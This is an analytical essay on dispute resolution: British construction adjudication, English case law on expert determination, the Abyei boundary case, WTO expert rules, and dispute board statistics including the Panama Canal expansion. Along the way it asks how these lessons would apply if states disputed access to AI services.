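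British adjudication is also popular. Nazzini and Godhe counted 2,264 referrals in the year to April 2024, the highest number on record and 9% more than the year before. In February 2026, King and colleagues still described the King's College reports as the best statistics available. Adjudicators now handle large and complicated claims as well as simple ones, according to Boulding (2023), and they often need more than 28 days. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey, 16% of respondents said a typical case finished within 28 days, 48% said 29 to 42 days, and most of the rest said 43 to 75 days.

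Supporters also often cite the survey's finding that 52% of respondents reported that none of their adjudicated disputes went on to court or arbitration during the year, while a further 18% reported that fewer than one in twenty did. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because about half the respondents had taken part in only one to five adjudications that year. Even if one dispute in ten went further, a person with three cases would have about a 73% chance of seeing none do so. The loser may also accept a decision they think is wrong because they do not want to pay for further proceedings.

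The British system can also require a company to pay before any expert has assessed, even provisionally, what the work is worth. A company that wants to pay less than its contractor has billed must give notice by a deadline. If it misses the deadline, it must pay the whole bill, however inflated, before the courts will let it start an adjudication about the work's true value. Lawyers call contractors' claims for these payments "smash and grab", and 63% of respondents named them among the most common types.

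Quick decisions that may be wrong need adjudicators whom both sides trust. King and colleagues cite an earlier King's College finding that 40% of users had at least once suspected an adjudicator of bias. They also quote an unnamed speaker, apparently an adjudicator, who says "We are not paid to get it right" and adds that the job is to decide on time. Companies can tolerate this attitude partly because a court will hear the case again. A government might be less willing to accept it when the finding concerns its own security decisions.

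### When "conclusive" does not mean final

English judges may read a pay-first rule into a contract that doesn't clearly state one. In January 2023, the UK Supreme Court decided *Sara & Hossein v Blacks Outdoor*, a case about a shop lease in Liverpool. The lease made the landlord's certificate of service charges "conclusive" except in cases of manifest or mathematical error or fraud. The landlord claimed about £400,000, according to Stevens & Bolton's *"Pay now, argue later", says Supreme Court in latest service charge dispute* (2023).

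The landlord argued that the tenant had to pay and could not dispute the charges later. The tenant argued that it could dispute them before paying. *Between Scylla and Charybdis in Contractual Interpretation* calls these positions "pay now, argue never" and "argue now, pay later". Four of the five judges rejected both. According to Campbell (2023), in *Case Comment*, and Estates Gazette's *Commercial service charges*, they held that the certificate settled what the tenant had to pay now but did not stop the tenant from claiming the money back. Lord Briggs dissented.

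The majority's solution protected the landlord's cash flow without making the landlord the final judge of its own bill. The word "conclusive" could cause the same uncertainty if two states used it to describe a panel's findings, even though English lease law would not normally govern their agreement. They would do better to state whether a tribunal can reopen a finding and whether they must act on it in the meantime.

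### Getting the money back

Requiring a party to pay first is reasonable only if it can recover its money later. On the Panama Canal expansion, arbitrators made contractors repay sums that a board had awarded them. Under clause 21.4.3 of FIDIC's 2017 contract, money that a board awards is due immediately. The board can require the recipient to provide security, but only if a party asks for it and the board has reasonable grounds to believe that the recipient could not repay if arbitrators reversed the decision. The board chooses the form of security, such as a bank guarantee. The 1999 contract had no equivalent provision.

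Suppose the dam's contractor wins $10 million but is close to bankruptcy. The board could order the owner to pay and the contractor to obtain a bank guarantee for the same amount. If arbitrators later reversed the decision and the contractor had gone bankrupt, the owner would collect from the bank.

However, requiring security weakens the rule's main benefit. A bank will charge for the guarantee and may demand collateral, so the contractor might have to lock up much of the cash it has just received. The contractors who most need quick payment are also the least able to offer security. The clause contains no formula for resolving this conflict. A sensible board would probably ask how much security the owner really needs and whether the owner's failure to pay caused the contractor's difficulties.

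English courts consider similar questions when a losing party asks for a stay, which suspends enforcement. In *Bouygues*, the best-known example of a court enforcing an adjudicator's error, Dahl-Jensen was already in liquidation. Any money Bouygues paid would have gone to Dahl-Jensen's creditors generally, and Bouygues could have expected to recover only a fraction of it. The Court of Appeal therefore upheld the mistaken decision but suspended payment.

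Later cases set limits on this protection. Under *Wimbledon v Vago* (2005), a court will usually grant a stay if the recipient is insolvent. It will usually refuse one if the recipient was in much the same financial position when the parties signed the contract, because the payer accepted that risk. It will also usually refuse if the payer's failure to pay was a significant cause of the recipient's financial trouble. Otherwise a payer could push the recipient towards insolvency by withholding money and then use the insolvency as a reason not to pay.

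An insolvent company can still start an adjudication, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Bresco v Lonsdale* (2020), but it may have trouble collecting any money it is awarded. If the payer has a substantial claim of its own against the company, courts are reluctant to order payment and expect clear evidence of adequate security. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey, 18% of respondents had taken part in an adjudication that an insolvent party started during the year, but only 1% had seen such a party try to enforce a decision in court.

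These safeguards work because money is easy to return. Any dollar can replace another, interest covers most of the cost of waiting, and a bank can guarantee repayment before the payer hands anything over. English judges can tolerate an obvious error that shifts a subcontractor's account by £349,000 because another tribunal can reverse it, and they suspend payment when reversal looks unlikely. A bank guarantee could not restore a valley that an owner had flooded on a board's orders, or a developer's exclusive control of model weights that another state had copied. If the parties want a panel to decide quickly in such cases, they need to limit its provisional orders to steps that a tribunal can later undo.

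## Expert determination and the grounds for setting it aside

Parties who want a single decision and no second hearing can choose expert determination over a dispute board. They might ask an expert to value a block of shares, measure the density of a fuel cargo, or decide how partners should split a year's profits. The contract usually provides that the specialist acts as an expert, not an arbitrator, and that the decision is "final and binding".

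English judges have worked out in some detail when a party can have an expert's decision set aside. Nearly all their cases concern companies, or public bodies dealing with companies, so they are only a rough guide to what governments would accept.

### An expert is not an arbitrator

England's Arbitration Act 1996 requires arbitrators to give each side a reasonable opportunity to put its case, and a court can set aside an award if a serious failure to do so causes substantial injustice. No equivalent statute governs experts. In *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011), Lord Justice Thomas of the English Court of Appeal explained that experts choose their own procedure unless the parties lay one down. Conduct that would look unfair in an arbitration rarely gives a party grounds to challenge an expert's decision.

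An expert asked about a cargo can therefore take samples, run the tests and issue a certificate without hearing from either side. Parties who want more protection have to write it into the contract. The lease of a Liverpool shop in the UK Supreme Court case *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings Ltd v Blacks Outdoor Retail Ltd* (2023) included such a clause. It required an independent valuer to let both landlord and tenant comment before deciding a disagreement about the tenant's share of the building's costs.

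This informality makes an expert's decision harder to enforce. Like a dispute board's decision, it is not an arbitral award, so the New York Convention generally does not cover it. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to sue for breach of contract, or start an arbitration if the contract provides for one. That case should be short, because the judge or arbitrator normally will not reconsider the expert's answer.

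Unlike a party that loses before a dispute board, a party that loses before an expert usually cannot take the whole dispute to arbitrators, so it has much more reason to argue that the expert lacked the power to decide.

### Why a wrong answer can stand

Lord Denning explained in *Campbell v Edwards* (1976) that if two people agree to let a valuer fix a price, and the valuer does so honestly, they must accept the figure even if it is mistaken, because that is what they agreed to do. In *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991), another judge held that an expert's decision is binding if the expert answered the right question in the wrong way, but void if the expert answered the wrong question.

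Many contracts soften this with a narrow exception for manifest error. In the shop-lease case, the Supreme Court said that a party must normally be able to show the error readily, through an investigation "limited in both time and extent". A good argument that the decision is wrong is not enough, even if a full trial would eventually prove the argument right.

A recent dispute over West Ham United shows what kind of expert decision this leaves standing. The football club's owner, WH Holding, has a 99-year concession to play at the London Stadium, which a public body called E20 controls. WH Holding had agreed to pay E20 a share of the proceeds if the club's main shareholders sold at a high enough price. In November 2021 an investor bought some of their shares and also paid £18 million for an option to buy more. Both sides accepted that the purchase triggered a payment of about £2.5 million,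 but they disagreed about whether the option fee counted too, which would add £3.6 million. An expert treated the purchase and the option as one transaction and decided that the fee counted.

In January 2025 a High Court judge set the decision aside for manifest error, but the Court of Appeal unanimously restored it on 23 February 2026. CMS's *VAR*, a law firm's note on the ruling, reports that the appeal judges accepted they might have preferred WH Holding's reading had they been interpreting the contract themselves. But the expert's reading was arguable, so the money was due. RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations* recounts that the judges also declined to make the test more elaborate, for instance by treating a mistake in applying a contractual formula as a special case.

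The result follows from what the parties agreed, but making the decision final didn't keep them out of court. WH Holding began its claim in December 2023, and the litigation lasted 26 months. One judge thought there was an obvious error and three others thought there was none, so a party can't be very sure in advance how a court would decide its own case.

Parties can also allow wider review. In a December 2025 case summarised by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025), the contract made the expert's decision binding except for manifest error and questions of law. The court held that part of the decision did not bind the parties because of a legal error, which the other side had by then admitted. A clause like this allows the expert's legal mistakes to be corrected, but it also gives the losing party more grounds to litigate.

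### Departing from instructions

The parties agree to be bound by an expert's decision only if the expert does the job they set. In *Jones v Sherwood*, accountants had to determine the amount of a company's sales so that the parties could price its shares. They issued a certificate without reasons, and the Court of Appeal upheld it because they had done what the contract required. Lord Justice Dillon said a decision would not bind the parties if the expert valued the wrong number of shares or shares in the wrong company. The same would apply if an expert valued machinery himself when his instructions were to hire a specialist valuer, as had happened in an earlier case.

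*Veba v Petrotrade* (2001) is a far-reaching application of this principle. *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd*, a later judgment about a cargo of petrol, sets out the facts. Petrotrade sold Veba 25,000 tonnes of gasoil, a fuel similar to diesel, with a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre. The contract specified a particular laboratory method for measuring density and made an independent inspector's result final unless there was fraud or manifest error. The inspector reported 0.8750, just inside the limit, but had used a different method. When the cargo reached Veba's customer in Lebanon, a new test put the density above the maximum.

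Petrotrade had a respectable defence, because the inspector's method was more accurate than the one in the contract and was customary at the Antwerp terminal, and another clause called for testing in the customary manner. The Court of Appeal still held that the result did not bind Veba. Lord Justice Simon Brown reasoned that a party has not agreed to accept the result of a test it did not choose. On his view, any departure from instructions invalidates the result unless it is so trivial that it obviously could make no difference to either side, and the challenger does not have to show that the departure changed the result. Lord Justice Dyson would have asked instead whether the parties would reasonably have regarded the departure as enough to invalidate the decision.

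A High Court judge had already been similarly strict in *Shell UK Ltd et al v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999), ruling that an expert's use of software almost equivalent to the agreed program was a material departure.

Under these rulings, a determination may bind the parties even if the expert performed the agreed test badly, but not if the expert substituted a better test and performed it well. The strict rule is defensible despite this odd result, because different methods can give slightly different results and Veba's cargo was within 0.001 of the limit. A seller and buyer who choose a method in advance know what risk they are taking. But technology makes old methods obsolete, and a guarantee of AI access that named a particular performance test could bind a panel to that test long after engineers had stopped trusting it. The parties would need to agree on who could replace the test, and how.

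A party bound by a careless determination may be able to recover its loss from the expert. In *AIC*, the trial judge held that the inspection company owed both the seller and the buyer a duty to take reasonable care. Experts deciding a dispute between states would probably want immunity from such claims before agreeing to serve, since the sums could far exceed any insurance they could get.

### Fraud and partiality

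A court can set aside a decision for fraud or collusion even if the parties agreed that it would be final. In Lord Denning's words, "Fraud or collusion unravels everything." Haynes Boone's *You do the maths*, another law firm's commentary on the West Ham case, also lists lack of impartiality among the few grounds on which a court will intervene.

Partiality is harder to establish against an expert than against a judge or arbitrator. In *Macro v Thompson*, the High Court held that a challenger must show the expert was actually partial, not just that the expert appeared so. Companies often choose a valuer who already knows the business, such as its own auditor, so a rule against apparent partiality would defeat many arrangements that both sides wanted. The actual-partiality rule suits governments less well. A state that lost an important case might suspect the expert of partiality but be unable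 to prove it, so it would want to examine each candidate's employers, clients and nationality before the appointment.

### Who decides what the expert was asked?

When an expert has power only over a defined question, an English court always makes the final decision on whether a dispute falls within it. *Barclays* established this even though the contract in that case seemed to provide for the opposite.

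Alan Burnell, a former Barclays executive, set up two hedge funds with £250 million from the bank. Barclays also became a partner in Nylon, the firm that managed the funds. Under the partnership agreement, an accountant would settle disputes about how much profit each partner should receive. The accountant could also decide what the agreement meant and whether a dispute was within his powers, and his decision would be final. After Barclays withdrew its money, Nylon argued that the bank's profits on its own investment should be divided among the partners. Barclays asked a court to rule that they should not, and Nylon asked the court to leave the matter to the accountant.

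The Court of Appeal refused to wait for an accountant to rule on his own powers. Such a ruling could never be final, whatever the contract provided, so it would have been wasteful to let him consider the whole dispute and only then discover that he had no power to hear it. The court held that the clause applied only after Burnell had allocated the profits. He had not yet done so, which left nothing for an accountant to decide.

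The court also declined to read the clause broadly. English judges read arbitration clauses broadly because they assume that sensible businesses want a single tribunal to hear all their disputes. But parties who appoint an expert have usually given the expert only some questions and left the rest to a court or arbitrators. Judges therefore do not presume that a doubtful question belongs to the expert.

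A court's power to rule on what an expert may decide protects a party from an expert who takes on too much. A reluctant party can also use it to cause delay, because the court can decide a real dispute about the expert's powers before the expert has started. Two states would have the further difficulty that no court automatically has authority to rule on the powers of an expert they have appointed. Unless their agreement names a court, each government can decide for itself that the expert went too far.

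### Where a technical question turns into a legal one

Most arguments about an expert's mandate concern how much law the parties meant the expert to decide. Few real questions are purely technical or purely legal. For example, an engineer is qualified to determine how hot a turbine ran, but has no special skill in interpreting the warranty to decide whether the owner forfeited it by running the turbine that hot.

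Suppose one state promises to send 10 million cubic metres of natural gas a day to another through a pipeline. The gas must have a minimum heating value, and the contract excuses shortfalls caused by "events beyond the seller's reasonable control". After a bad month, the buyer complains, and the parties turn to an expert.

**How much gas arrived?** An expert can mostly answer this by reading the meters, checking their calibration, correcting for temperature and pressure, and looking for leaks. But suppose the seller promised 10 million cubic metres a day, and the expert finds that 11 million arrived on each of 20 days and 8 million on each of the other ten. The monthly total is 300 million, an average of 10 million a day. The seller kept its promise if the promise was a monthly average, but broke it ten times if it applied to each day. Which of these applies depends on the contract, which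 should specify the period if it is well drafted.

To decide whether gas met the contract's specification, an expert can measure its heating value in a laboratory, but engineers use two versions of that figure. The gross value includes heat recovered by condensing the water vapour that burning produces. The net value excludes that heat and is about 10% lower for natural gas. If the contract requires at least 36 megajoules per cubic metre but does not specify which value applies, gas with a gross value of 38 and a net value of roughly 34 passes on the first measure and fails on the second. Choosing between them is a question of interpretation, even though industry practice may show what the parties meant and an engineer will know that practice better than a judge.

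Lord Hoffmann, then an appeal judge, suggested how to divide such questions in *Mercury v Director General of Telecommunications* (1994). His opinion was a dissent, but the House of Lords later allowed the appeal. If the contract tells an expert to apply certain principles, he reasoned, the parties have agreed to those principles as correctly understood, so an expert who misunderstands them has exceeded their authority. If a term is imprecise enough to leave room for judgment, the parties have accepted the expert's judgment. On this approach, a court could correct an expert who used the net value when the contract meant gross. It would probably not interfere if the contract required gas "suitable for household use" and the expert decided that a slightly sulphurous batch was suitable.

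If the seller argues that a compressor breakdown excuses the shortfall, the expert can establish when the compressor failed, why, and whether a spare part would have got it running within a day. Those findings may settle the case in practice, but somebody still has to decide whether "reasonable control" required the seller to stock the part, which side has to prove the cause, and whether the seller lost its excuse by reporting the failure late. If the seller's own government had ordered the cut, the central issue would be whether a state can rely on its own order as an event beyond its control, and an engineer could say almost nothing useful about that.

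English law has not fully settled what happens when an expert gets a point of law wrong. In *Barclays*, Lord Neuberger doubted that the broad statement in *Nikko* was safe to rely on. He questioned whether parties would want an accountant or surveyor with no legal training to decide a point of law without recourse to a court, especially as even arbitration allows some appeals on law. Thomas saw force in this but left the point open. But under the West Ham decision, if a contract sends a dispute about meaning to the expert and allows review only for manifest error, the expert's interpretation stands unless it is obviously wrong.

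Lord Neuberger also suggested that an expert who has to decide a disputed legal point should explain the choice and state what the result would have been on the other view. In the gas dispute, the expert would report that the gas met the requirement if the contract meant gross heating value and fell about 5% short if it meant net. A tribunal could later choose between the two readings without repeating any tests. This takes the expert little extra work and would make sense between states, because governments may accept a laboratory's measurements more readily than its reading of their treaty. It doesn't work as well for excuses, where the possible combinations of legal and factual findings multiply quickly.

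### Abyei: a "final and binding" boundary

In 2005 Sudan's government and the southern rebel movement, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), signed a peace agreement that ended decades of civil war. They had not agreed on the boundaries of Abyei, an oil-rich area between north and south, so they left the question to a boundaries commission that included five outside experts. The experts had to define "the area of the nine Ngok Dinka chiefdoms transferred to Kordofan in 1905". Kordofan was a northern province.

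The parties disagreed about what the phrase meant, although the task appears to be one for historians and geographers. The government took it to mean the land that colonial officials had moved from one province to another in 1905, which it said ended at a river. The SPLM/A took it to mean all the land where the nine chiefdoms lived in that year, which reached much further north. Archives could help locate either area, but could not show which one the parties had asked for.

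The experts reported in July 2005, broadly favouring the SPLM/A's reading. The Enough Project, an American advocacy group, notes that their report was supposed to be a "final and binding decision". The government refused to accept it. WilmerHale's *Award rendered in ground breaking Abyei international arbitration* (2009) says the SPLM/A was ready to carry out the decision, while the government maintained that the experts had exceeded their mandate. WilmerHale represented the SPLM/A, but nobody seriously disputes this part of its account.

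Nothing could force the government to comply. Three years passed, and Abyei town burned in fighting. In July 2008 the two sides agreed to put the report before five arbitrators, according to *Abyei Arbitration*, a summary from the American Society of International Law. The arbitrators would first decide only whether the experts had exceeded their mandate. If they had not, the parties would have to implement the report immediately; otherwise, the arbitrators would draw the boundary themselves.

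In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2009), the tribunal reasoned that the parties must have foreseen that the arbitrators might think the experts wrong on the facts or the law and still have to uphold them. For its first task, it therefore asked only whether the report was a reasonable, "or at least a not unreasonable", way of carrying out the mandate. It noted that courts in the United States and Britain also defer to specialist bodies on matters within their expertise, as German courts do to a lesser extent. It added that the experts had used scientific methods and the arbitrators legal ones, so a fresh review would almost certainly have produced a different line. The tribunal's approach is close to the English one, although it was based mainly on the wording of the parties' agreement.

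Among other complaints, the government alleged that the experts had interviewed Ngok Dinka witnesses without telling it, relied on an email they had obtained on their own initiative, and taken account of where the oil fields lay. The tribunal accepted the experts' basic reading of their mandate but held that they had exceeded it by giving too little reasoning for the eastern and western lines. Sudan Tribune's *Abyei Arbitration court redefines bonders of the disputed area* (2009) quotes its finding that the choice of western line was "entirely unreasoned". The tribunal drew new lines, which put the Heglig oil field outside Abyei.

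The court in *Jones v Sherwood* upheld an accountants' certificate that gave no reasons, whereas the Abyei tribunal set aside part of the experts' boundary because they had given too few. The difference seems justified because a government has to explain to its public why it is giving up territory. Some lawyers think the tribunal was too demanding. *The Abyei Arbitration and the Rule of Law* (2017) criticises its conclusion that the experts had exceeded their mandate, though Gary Born, who co-wrote the article, had been counsel for the SPLM/A.

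The Abyei case gives little reason to hope that the words "final and binding" will hold a government to an expert's answer. Sudan's government agreed in advance to be bound by the result, rejected it, and ended up with a better boundary than it would have had by complying. The narrow review preserved part of the experts' work and let the government accept a boundary without admitting that it had been wrong to refuse the first one. Even so, Sudanese troops seized Abyei town in May 2011. The parties had recently been at war, only one of them was a state, and the dispute involved land and oil, so a promise to comply was much harder to keep than it would be in a disagreement about a measurement.

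### The WTO experts whom panels must obey

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a rule that gives experts even more authority on paper. Its subsidies agreement, in force since 1995, bans certain subsidies outright, mainly those paid only to firms that export or that use domestic goods instead of imports. When one member accuses another of paying such a subsidy, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case. Under Article 4.5, the panel may ask the Permanent Group of Experts, five independent specialists elected by a committee of WTO members, whether the measure is a prohibited subsidy. The experts must give the accused government a chance to show that the measure is not prohibited. The panel must then accept their conclusion "without modification".

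Panels appear never to have used this power, and with no request to examine, it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons explains this. The experts' answer would decide most of the case, so asking for it would mean handing over the job the panel was appointed to do. The question is also largely legal. Deciding whether a grant depends on exports can require interpreting what the subsidies agreement means by a condition, which trade lawyers on a panel may feel able to do themselves. WTO rules also let panels instead consult experts whose advice they can reject, and panels have done so repeatedly in food safety disputes, where the questions are more scientific.

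Article 4.5 shows that governments will sign a treaty letting experts make the final decision on a sensitive question, at least when a panel must first choose to involve them. It is much weaker evidence that a government would comply with an adverse decision, because no government seems to have received one under it. In Abyei, the experts did reach a decision, and the losing side rejected it.

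## How dispute boards have fared in large infrastructure projects

Parties usually comply with dispute boards' decisions and seldom take them to arbitration. Geoff Smith and Leo Grutters presented one of the few international counts in May 2018, at a conference of the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, an association that promotes boards. According to Glover, they gathered 512 decisions and recommendations from 231 projects. Almost half the projects were roads or bridges, and nearly all used FIDIC contracts. The parties complied immediately with 66% of these decisions and recommendations. They took 32 to arbitration, and arbitrators overturned seven.

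### What seven reversals can prove

Glover calls seven out of 512, or 1.4%, powerful evidence that boards work. Seven out of 32 is 22%, and neither percentage measures how often boards are right.

The 1.4% figure is low partly because arbitrators can reverse only the decisions that reach them. A losing party may not go to arbitration because the sum is small, because it missed the deadline for objecting, or because it gave up the point in a wider settlement. If boards got 100 of the 512 decisions wrong but the losers took only seven of those to arbitration, the reversal rate would still be 1.4%. Ending a dispute matters a good deal to an owner who wants a road finished, and the figure is better evidence that boards end disputes than that they decide them correctly.

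The 22% figure is probably too high as a measure of error. Parties pay for an arbitration when they think they can win or when a lot of money is at stake, so the 32 cases likely included more than their share of doubtful decisions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 11% to 39% even if the 32 had been a random sample. Some of the arbitrations may have been unfinished or settled by 2018, in which case the reversal rate among those that reached an award was higher than 22%. Both percentages also count every disagreement as an error by the board, although the arbitrators often had more evidence than the board and could make mistakes of their own.

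For urgent disputes, the 66% rate of immediate compliance matters more than either reversal rate, because it means that parties did not immediately comply with about 174 findings. Even if all 32 arbitrated findings were among these, that leaves 142 findings, or 28% of the total, that were neither obeyed at once nor taken to arbitration. Presumably some losing parties paid late, while others negotiated a discount or ignored the board. A contractor can often cope with a payment that comes three months late. A hospital that has lost an AI service it depends on would have a harder time, and the losing party's delay could defeat the purpose of a quick ruling.

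### What users told King's College London

The 2024 survey by Nazzini and Macedo Moreira is larger, but it asked people for their impressions instead of tracing what happened to each decision. The 213 respondents were 156 individuals who work with boards, 34 companies and similar bodies, 18 institutions and five funders. They reported 4,019 boards in total, which may include duplicates that the researchers could not remove because the answers were anonymous.

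Respondents most often said that the whole board process took 76 to 90 days, close to the 84 days that FIDIC allows for a decision. Most said that litigation or arbitration followed in 0% to 10% of cases. That fits the 6% in Smith and Grutters' count, although the range is wide enough to include boards with very different records. Respondents most often said that the outcome of these later proceedings never differed substantially from the board's decision.

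Surprisingly, making a decision binding seems to change parties' behaviour very little. Individuals who answered the survey most often said that parties complied "most of the time" with both binding decisions and recommendations, and Nazzini and Macedo Moreira conclude that the two rates do not differ significantly. Companies most often said that parties complied with binding decisions "most of the time" but with recommendations only "sometimes". This is only weak evidence of a difference, because there were at most 34 companies and respondents may have understood these terms differently.

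The similarity has at least two possible explanations. Parties may comply mainly because they respect the board and expect arbitrators to agree with it, so that the legal duty adds little. Or they may choose recommendations mostly where they already trust each other, as on many American highway jobs, and binding decisions where they don't. In that case, the legal duty could increase compliance a lot without the comparison showing it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. The first would be good news for governments, which might accept a panel's advice more readily than its orders. But even a company that receives only a recommendation usually knows that a court or tribunal can eventually make it pay, and a government often doesn't face that prospect.

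Companies were also less enthusiastic than individuals, many of whom earn fees from boards. Half of the individuals called boards extremely useful for avoiding disputes, while the companies' most common answer, from 38%, was "somewhat useful". Among individuals, 83% said they had very rarely suspected a board's chair of bias, compared with 48% of companies. The companies pay for the boards and live with the results, so their view probably deserves more weight than their small number gives it in the totals.

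### What two American highway departments recorded

Highway departments have data on actual projects. Glover describes a 2002 audit in which Florida's transport department compared projects with dispute boards to 60 without them.

| | With a board | Without a board |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 11.5 days (1.84%) | 105.3 days (19.1%) |
| Average cost overrun | $1,675,369 (12.12%) | $1,448,997 (17.89%) |

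A panel of three part-time advisers is very unlikely to have caused all of this very large difference in delay. Projects with boards went over budget by more dollars but by a smaller percentage, which implies that their contracts were bigger, averaging roughly $13.8 million against $8.1 million for projects without boards. Bigger projects tend to attract more experienced contractors and more attention from senior officials, either of which could keep a project on schedule. The result also depends on whether the auditors measured delay from the original finishing date or an extended one, because recommending extensions is part of a board's job.

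Florida's arbitrations fell too, from 11 in 1998 to a total of two from 2006 to 2009. In California, contractors filed 36 arbitrations against the state's transport department, Caltrans, in 1996 and 57 in 1998. Caltrans made three-member boards compulsory on projects worth more than $10 million in 2000, and added a single adviser for smaller projects in 2007. From 2013 to 2017 it faced an average of 17 arbitrations a year. Boards probably caused at least part of the drop, since it followed their introduction in both states. But the departments may also have changed their contracts, staff or amount of construction in the same years.

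Caltrans also recorded which side its boards favoured. Of their recommendations on 1,182 issues, 48% favoured the contractor, 37% favoured Caltrans and 15% were split. Caltrans accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it, and contractors accepted 44% of those that went against them. Overall, the losing side accepted only about half of these recommendations.

That is well below the 66% immediate compliance in Smith and Grutters' survey, where most findings were binding. The gap suggests that a legal duty to comply may matter after all, though Californian highway contracts and international FIDIC contracts differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The Californian boards seem to have been useful even when one side rejected their advice. There were several hundred recorded rejections but few arbitrations each year, so the parties must have settled many of these issues themselves,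 presumably knowing the board's view of the merits. A recommendation can help parties bargain over money in this way, but it would do less for one that urgently needs a service restored.

### Who gets counted

Supporters of dispute boards have compiled most of the statistics on them. Glover was the Foundation's president when he published his review, and he also sat on the steering committee of the King's College survey. He discloses both roles and accepts that some readers will not consider the Foundation objective. In the Foundation's own 2010 survey, 116 of 929 people replied, and 72% of those were members. Such an interest affects who is sent a survey and who replies, though it doesn't make the figures false. A company whose board failed badly may not want to fill in a questionnaire about boards.

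In 2002, the researcher Kathleen Harmon sent out 703 questionnaires about dispute boards and got 456 back. Of the respondents, 79% said that having a board makes a project more likely to finish within budget. If contractors expected boards to save them money, competition should push some of them to bid less for contracts that have one. Many told Harmon they would recommend this, but 86% said they had never done it. One contractor explained that bidders set their margins from past costs and do not guess at future disputes, so any saving would reach prices slowly. This explanation is reasonable, but it still leaves little sign of the benefit in bid prices.

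The surveys also miss most projects on which the parties decided against a board. A 2024 study led by Yuting Chen examined Chinese firms' use of FIDIC contracts on 454 projects in 74 countries and found that parties deleted or amended the dispute board clause more often than any other. In the King's College survey, 26% of companies had discussed including a board and then left it out. Their reasons included cost, which respondents usually put at no more than 0.5% of the project's total, and the difficulty of enforcing a board's findings, which 43% of these companies cited. Research in Vietnam in 2022 found that parties used boards in fewer than 8% of disputes.

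When Sarwono Hardjomuljadi asked 45 Indonesian owners in 2020 why they were reluctant to use dispute boards, one of their main answers was trouble with national auditors. A public official who pays a contractor $5 million on the decision of three engineers may have to justify the payment to an auditor without a court judgment to support it. A minister who restored a foreign state's access to AI on a panel's decision would face similar questions from a parliament and a security service.

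Nobody has assigned boards to projects at random, so every comparison may partly reflect which owners choose them. Those owners may already keep good records and pay on time, and their projects might have gone well anyway. Australian research from 2014 found that more than 80% of projects with boards finished on or shortly after the contract date, against fewer than half for the industry as a whole, but well-run owners could account for that gap. Comparing California projects just above and below the value at which the state required a three-member board would be more informative than another questionnaire. After 2000, a project worth $10.5 million had to have a board and one worth $9.5 million did not, but the two should be alike in most other ways.

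Together, the counts are decent evidence that boards reduce the number of disputes that reach arbitration. They are much weaker evidence that boards decide correctly, or that parties comply when the stakes are high. Looking at individual projects helps with those two questions.

### The Panama Canal: the builders stop work

In August 2009 the Panama Canal Authority hired a consortium called Grupo Unidos por el Canal (GUPC) to design and build a third set of locks for larger ships. Sacyr of Spain and Impregilo of Italy led the group. The price was about $3.35 billion, and the overruns eventually exceeded $2.8 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Sacyr v. Panama and the Limits of Recasting Contract Claims*.

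The contract for the Panama Canal expansion was a heavily amended FIDIC form. *The Expansion of the Panama Canal and Its Ruling International Contract* (Nuviala Lapieza, 2017) explains that it provided for a three-member board within 42 days of the start of work and gave the board 84 days for each decision. The members were to visit the site once in the first year and twice a year after that. This was a standing board, but its scheduled visits were less frequent than FIDIC's current rules would require.

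The biggest early dispute was about the rock for the concrete. The locks needed some 5 million cubic metres of concrete, about three-quarters of it gravel and sand. The builders expected to make the gravel and sand by crushing basalt excavated on the Pacific side. They complained that the basalt was worse than the authority had led them to believe and produced too much fine wet material when crushed. They also said that the authority had been slow to approve their concrete mix.

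The builders stopped work early in 2014. ENR's *US Supreme Court Backs Panama Canal Owner in Dispute With Builders* reports that the stoppage lasted two months and that they cited overruns of more than $1.63 billion. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 13 March, and a financing deal allowed construction to continue.

A standing board is supposed to prevent crises like this stoppage, but the board played no visible part in ending it. It ruled on the basalt and the concrete on 31 December 2014, almost a year after the crews had stopped work. Perhaps no panel could have done better, since the builders' immediate problem was a shortage of cash, and an accurate finding about basalt would not have paid their suppliers that month.

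### The Panama Canal: the board's money goes back

The Maritime Executive's *Panama Canal Authority Appeals $233m Payout* reports that the board awarded the builders $233 million of the $463 million they claimed. The board found that the builders could not get the basalt that the authority had said would be available, and that the authority had delayed approval of the concrete mix without justification. Seatrade Maritime reported at the time that the board also granted 176 of the 265 extra days the builders had requested. Two of the three board members supported the decision.

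The authority challenged the award, and the builders also filed for arbitration, seeking $345 million, according to Marine Link. But the authority paid in the meantime, and ships began using the new locks in June 2016, while the arbitration was still at an early stage.

In September 2020 the arbitrators ordered the builders to return about $240 million, roughly as much as the board had awarded. Published accounts differ on the date and the total. Reuters' *Panama Canal Authority Wins $265 Million Arbitration Case Against Expansion Project Contractor* dates the ruling to 25 September. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which later reviewed it, gives 21 September, so the 25th is probably the day the authority announced its victory. The court puts the total at about $285 million. *Eleventh Circuit Enforces US$270 Million International Arbitration Award*, a note by the authority's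 lawyers, Vinson & Elkins, puts it at about $270 million, including much of the authority's legal costs. The totals most likely differ because the arbitrators issued a further award in February 2021 and because only some accounts include costs and interest. The court's date and total are the ones to use, and the $240 million covers the repayment alone.

Panama later summarised the arbitrators' reasons for disagreeing with the board in another case, *Sacyr S.A. v. The Republic of Panama*, in which a tribunal administered by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, issued an award in 2025. By Panama's account, the arbitrators found that the contract made the builders responsible for the basalt, that the builders should have tested it in bulk, and that the great majority of what they processed did make suitable gravel and sand. The contract supports the first point. In one clause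 the authority gave "no warranty" about the data it had supplied on ground conditions, and in another the parties agreed that the builders could not rely on certain geological reports for any claim.

The board and the arbitrators therefore seem to have differed on the law at least as much as on the quality of the rock. The board asked what the authority had told the builders to expect, while the arbitrators asked who had agreed to bear the risk if that turned out to be wrong. Whether a disclaimer covers poor basalt is a legal question. Sacyr complained that the award contradicted a board that had accepted half the claim, and its shares fell by a quarter, according to Newsroom Panama's *Canal award sends Spanish giant shares plunging 25%*. Investors had apparently expected Sacyr to keep the money the board had awarded.

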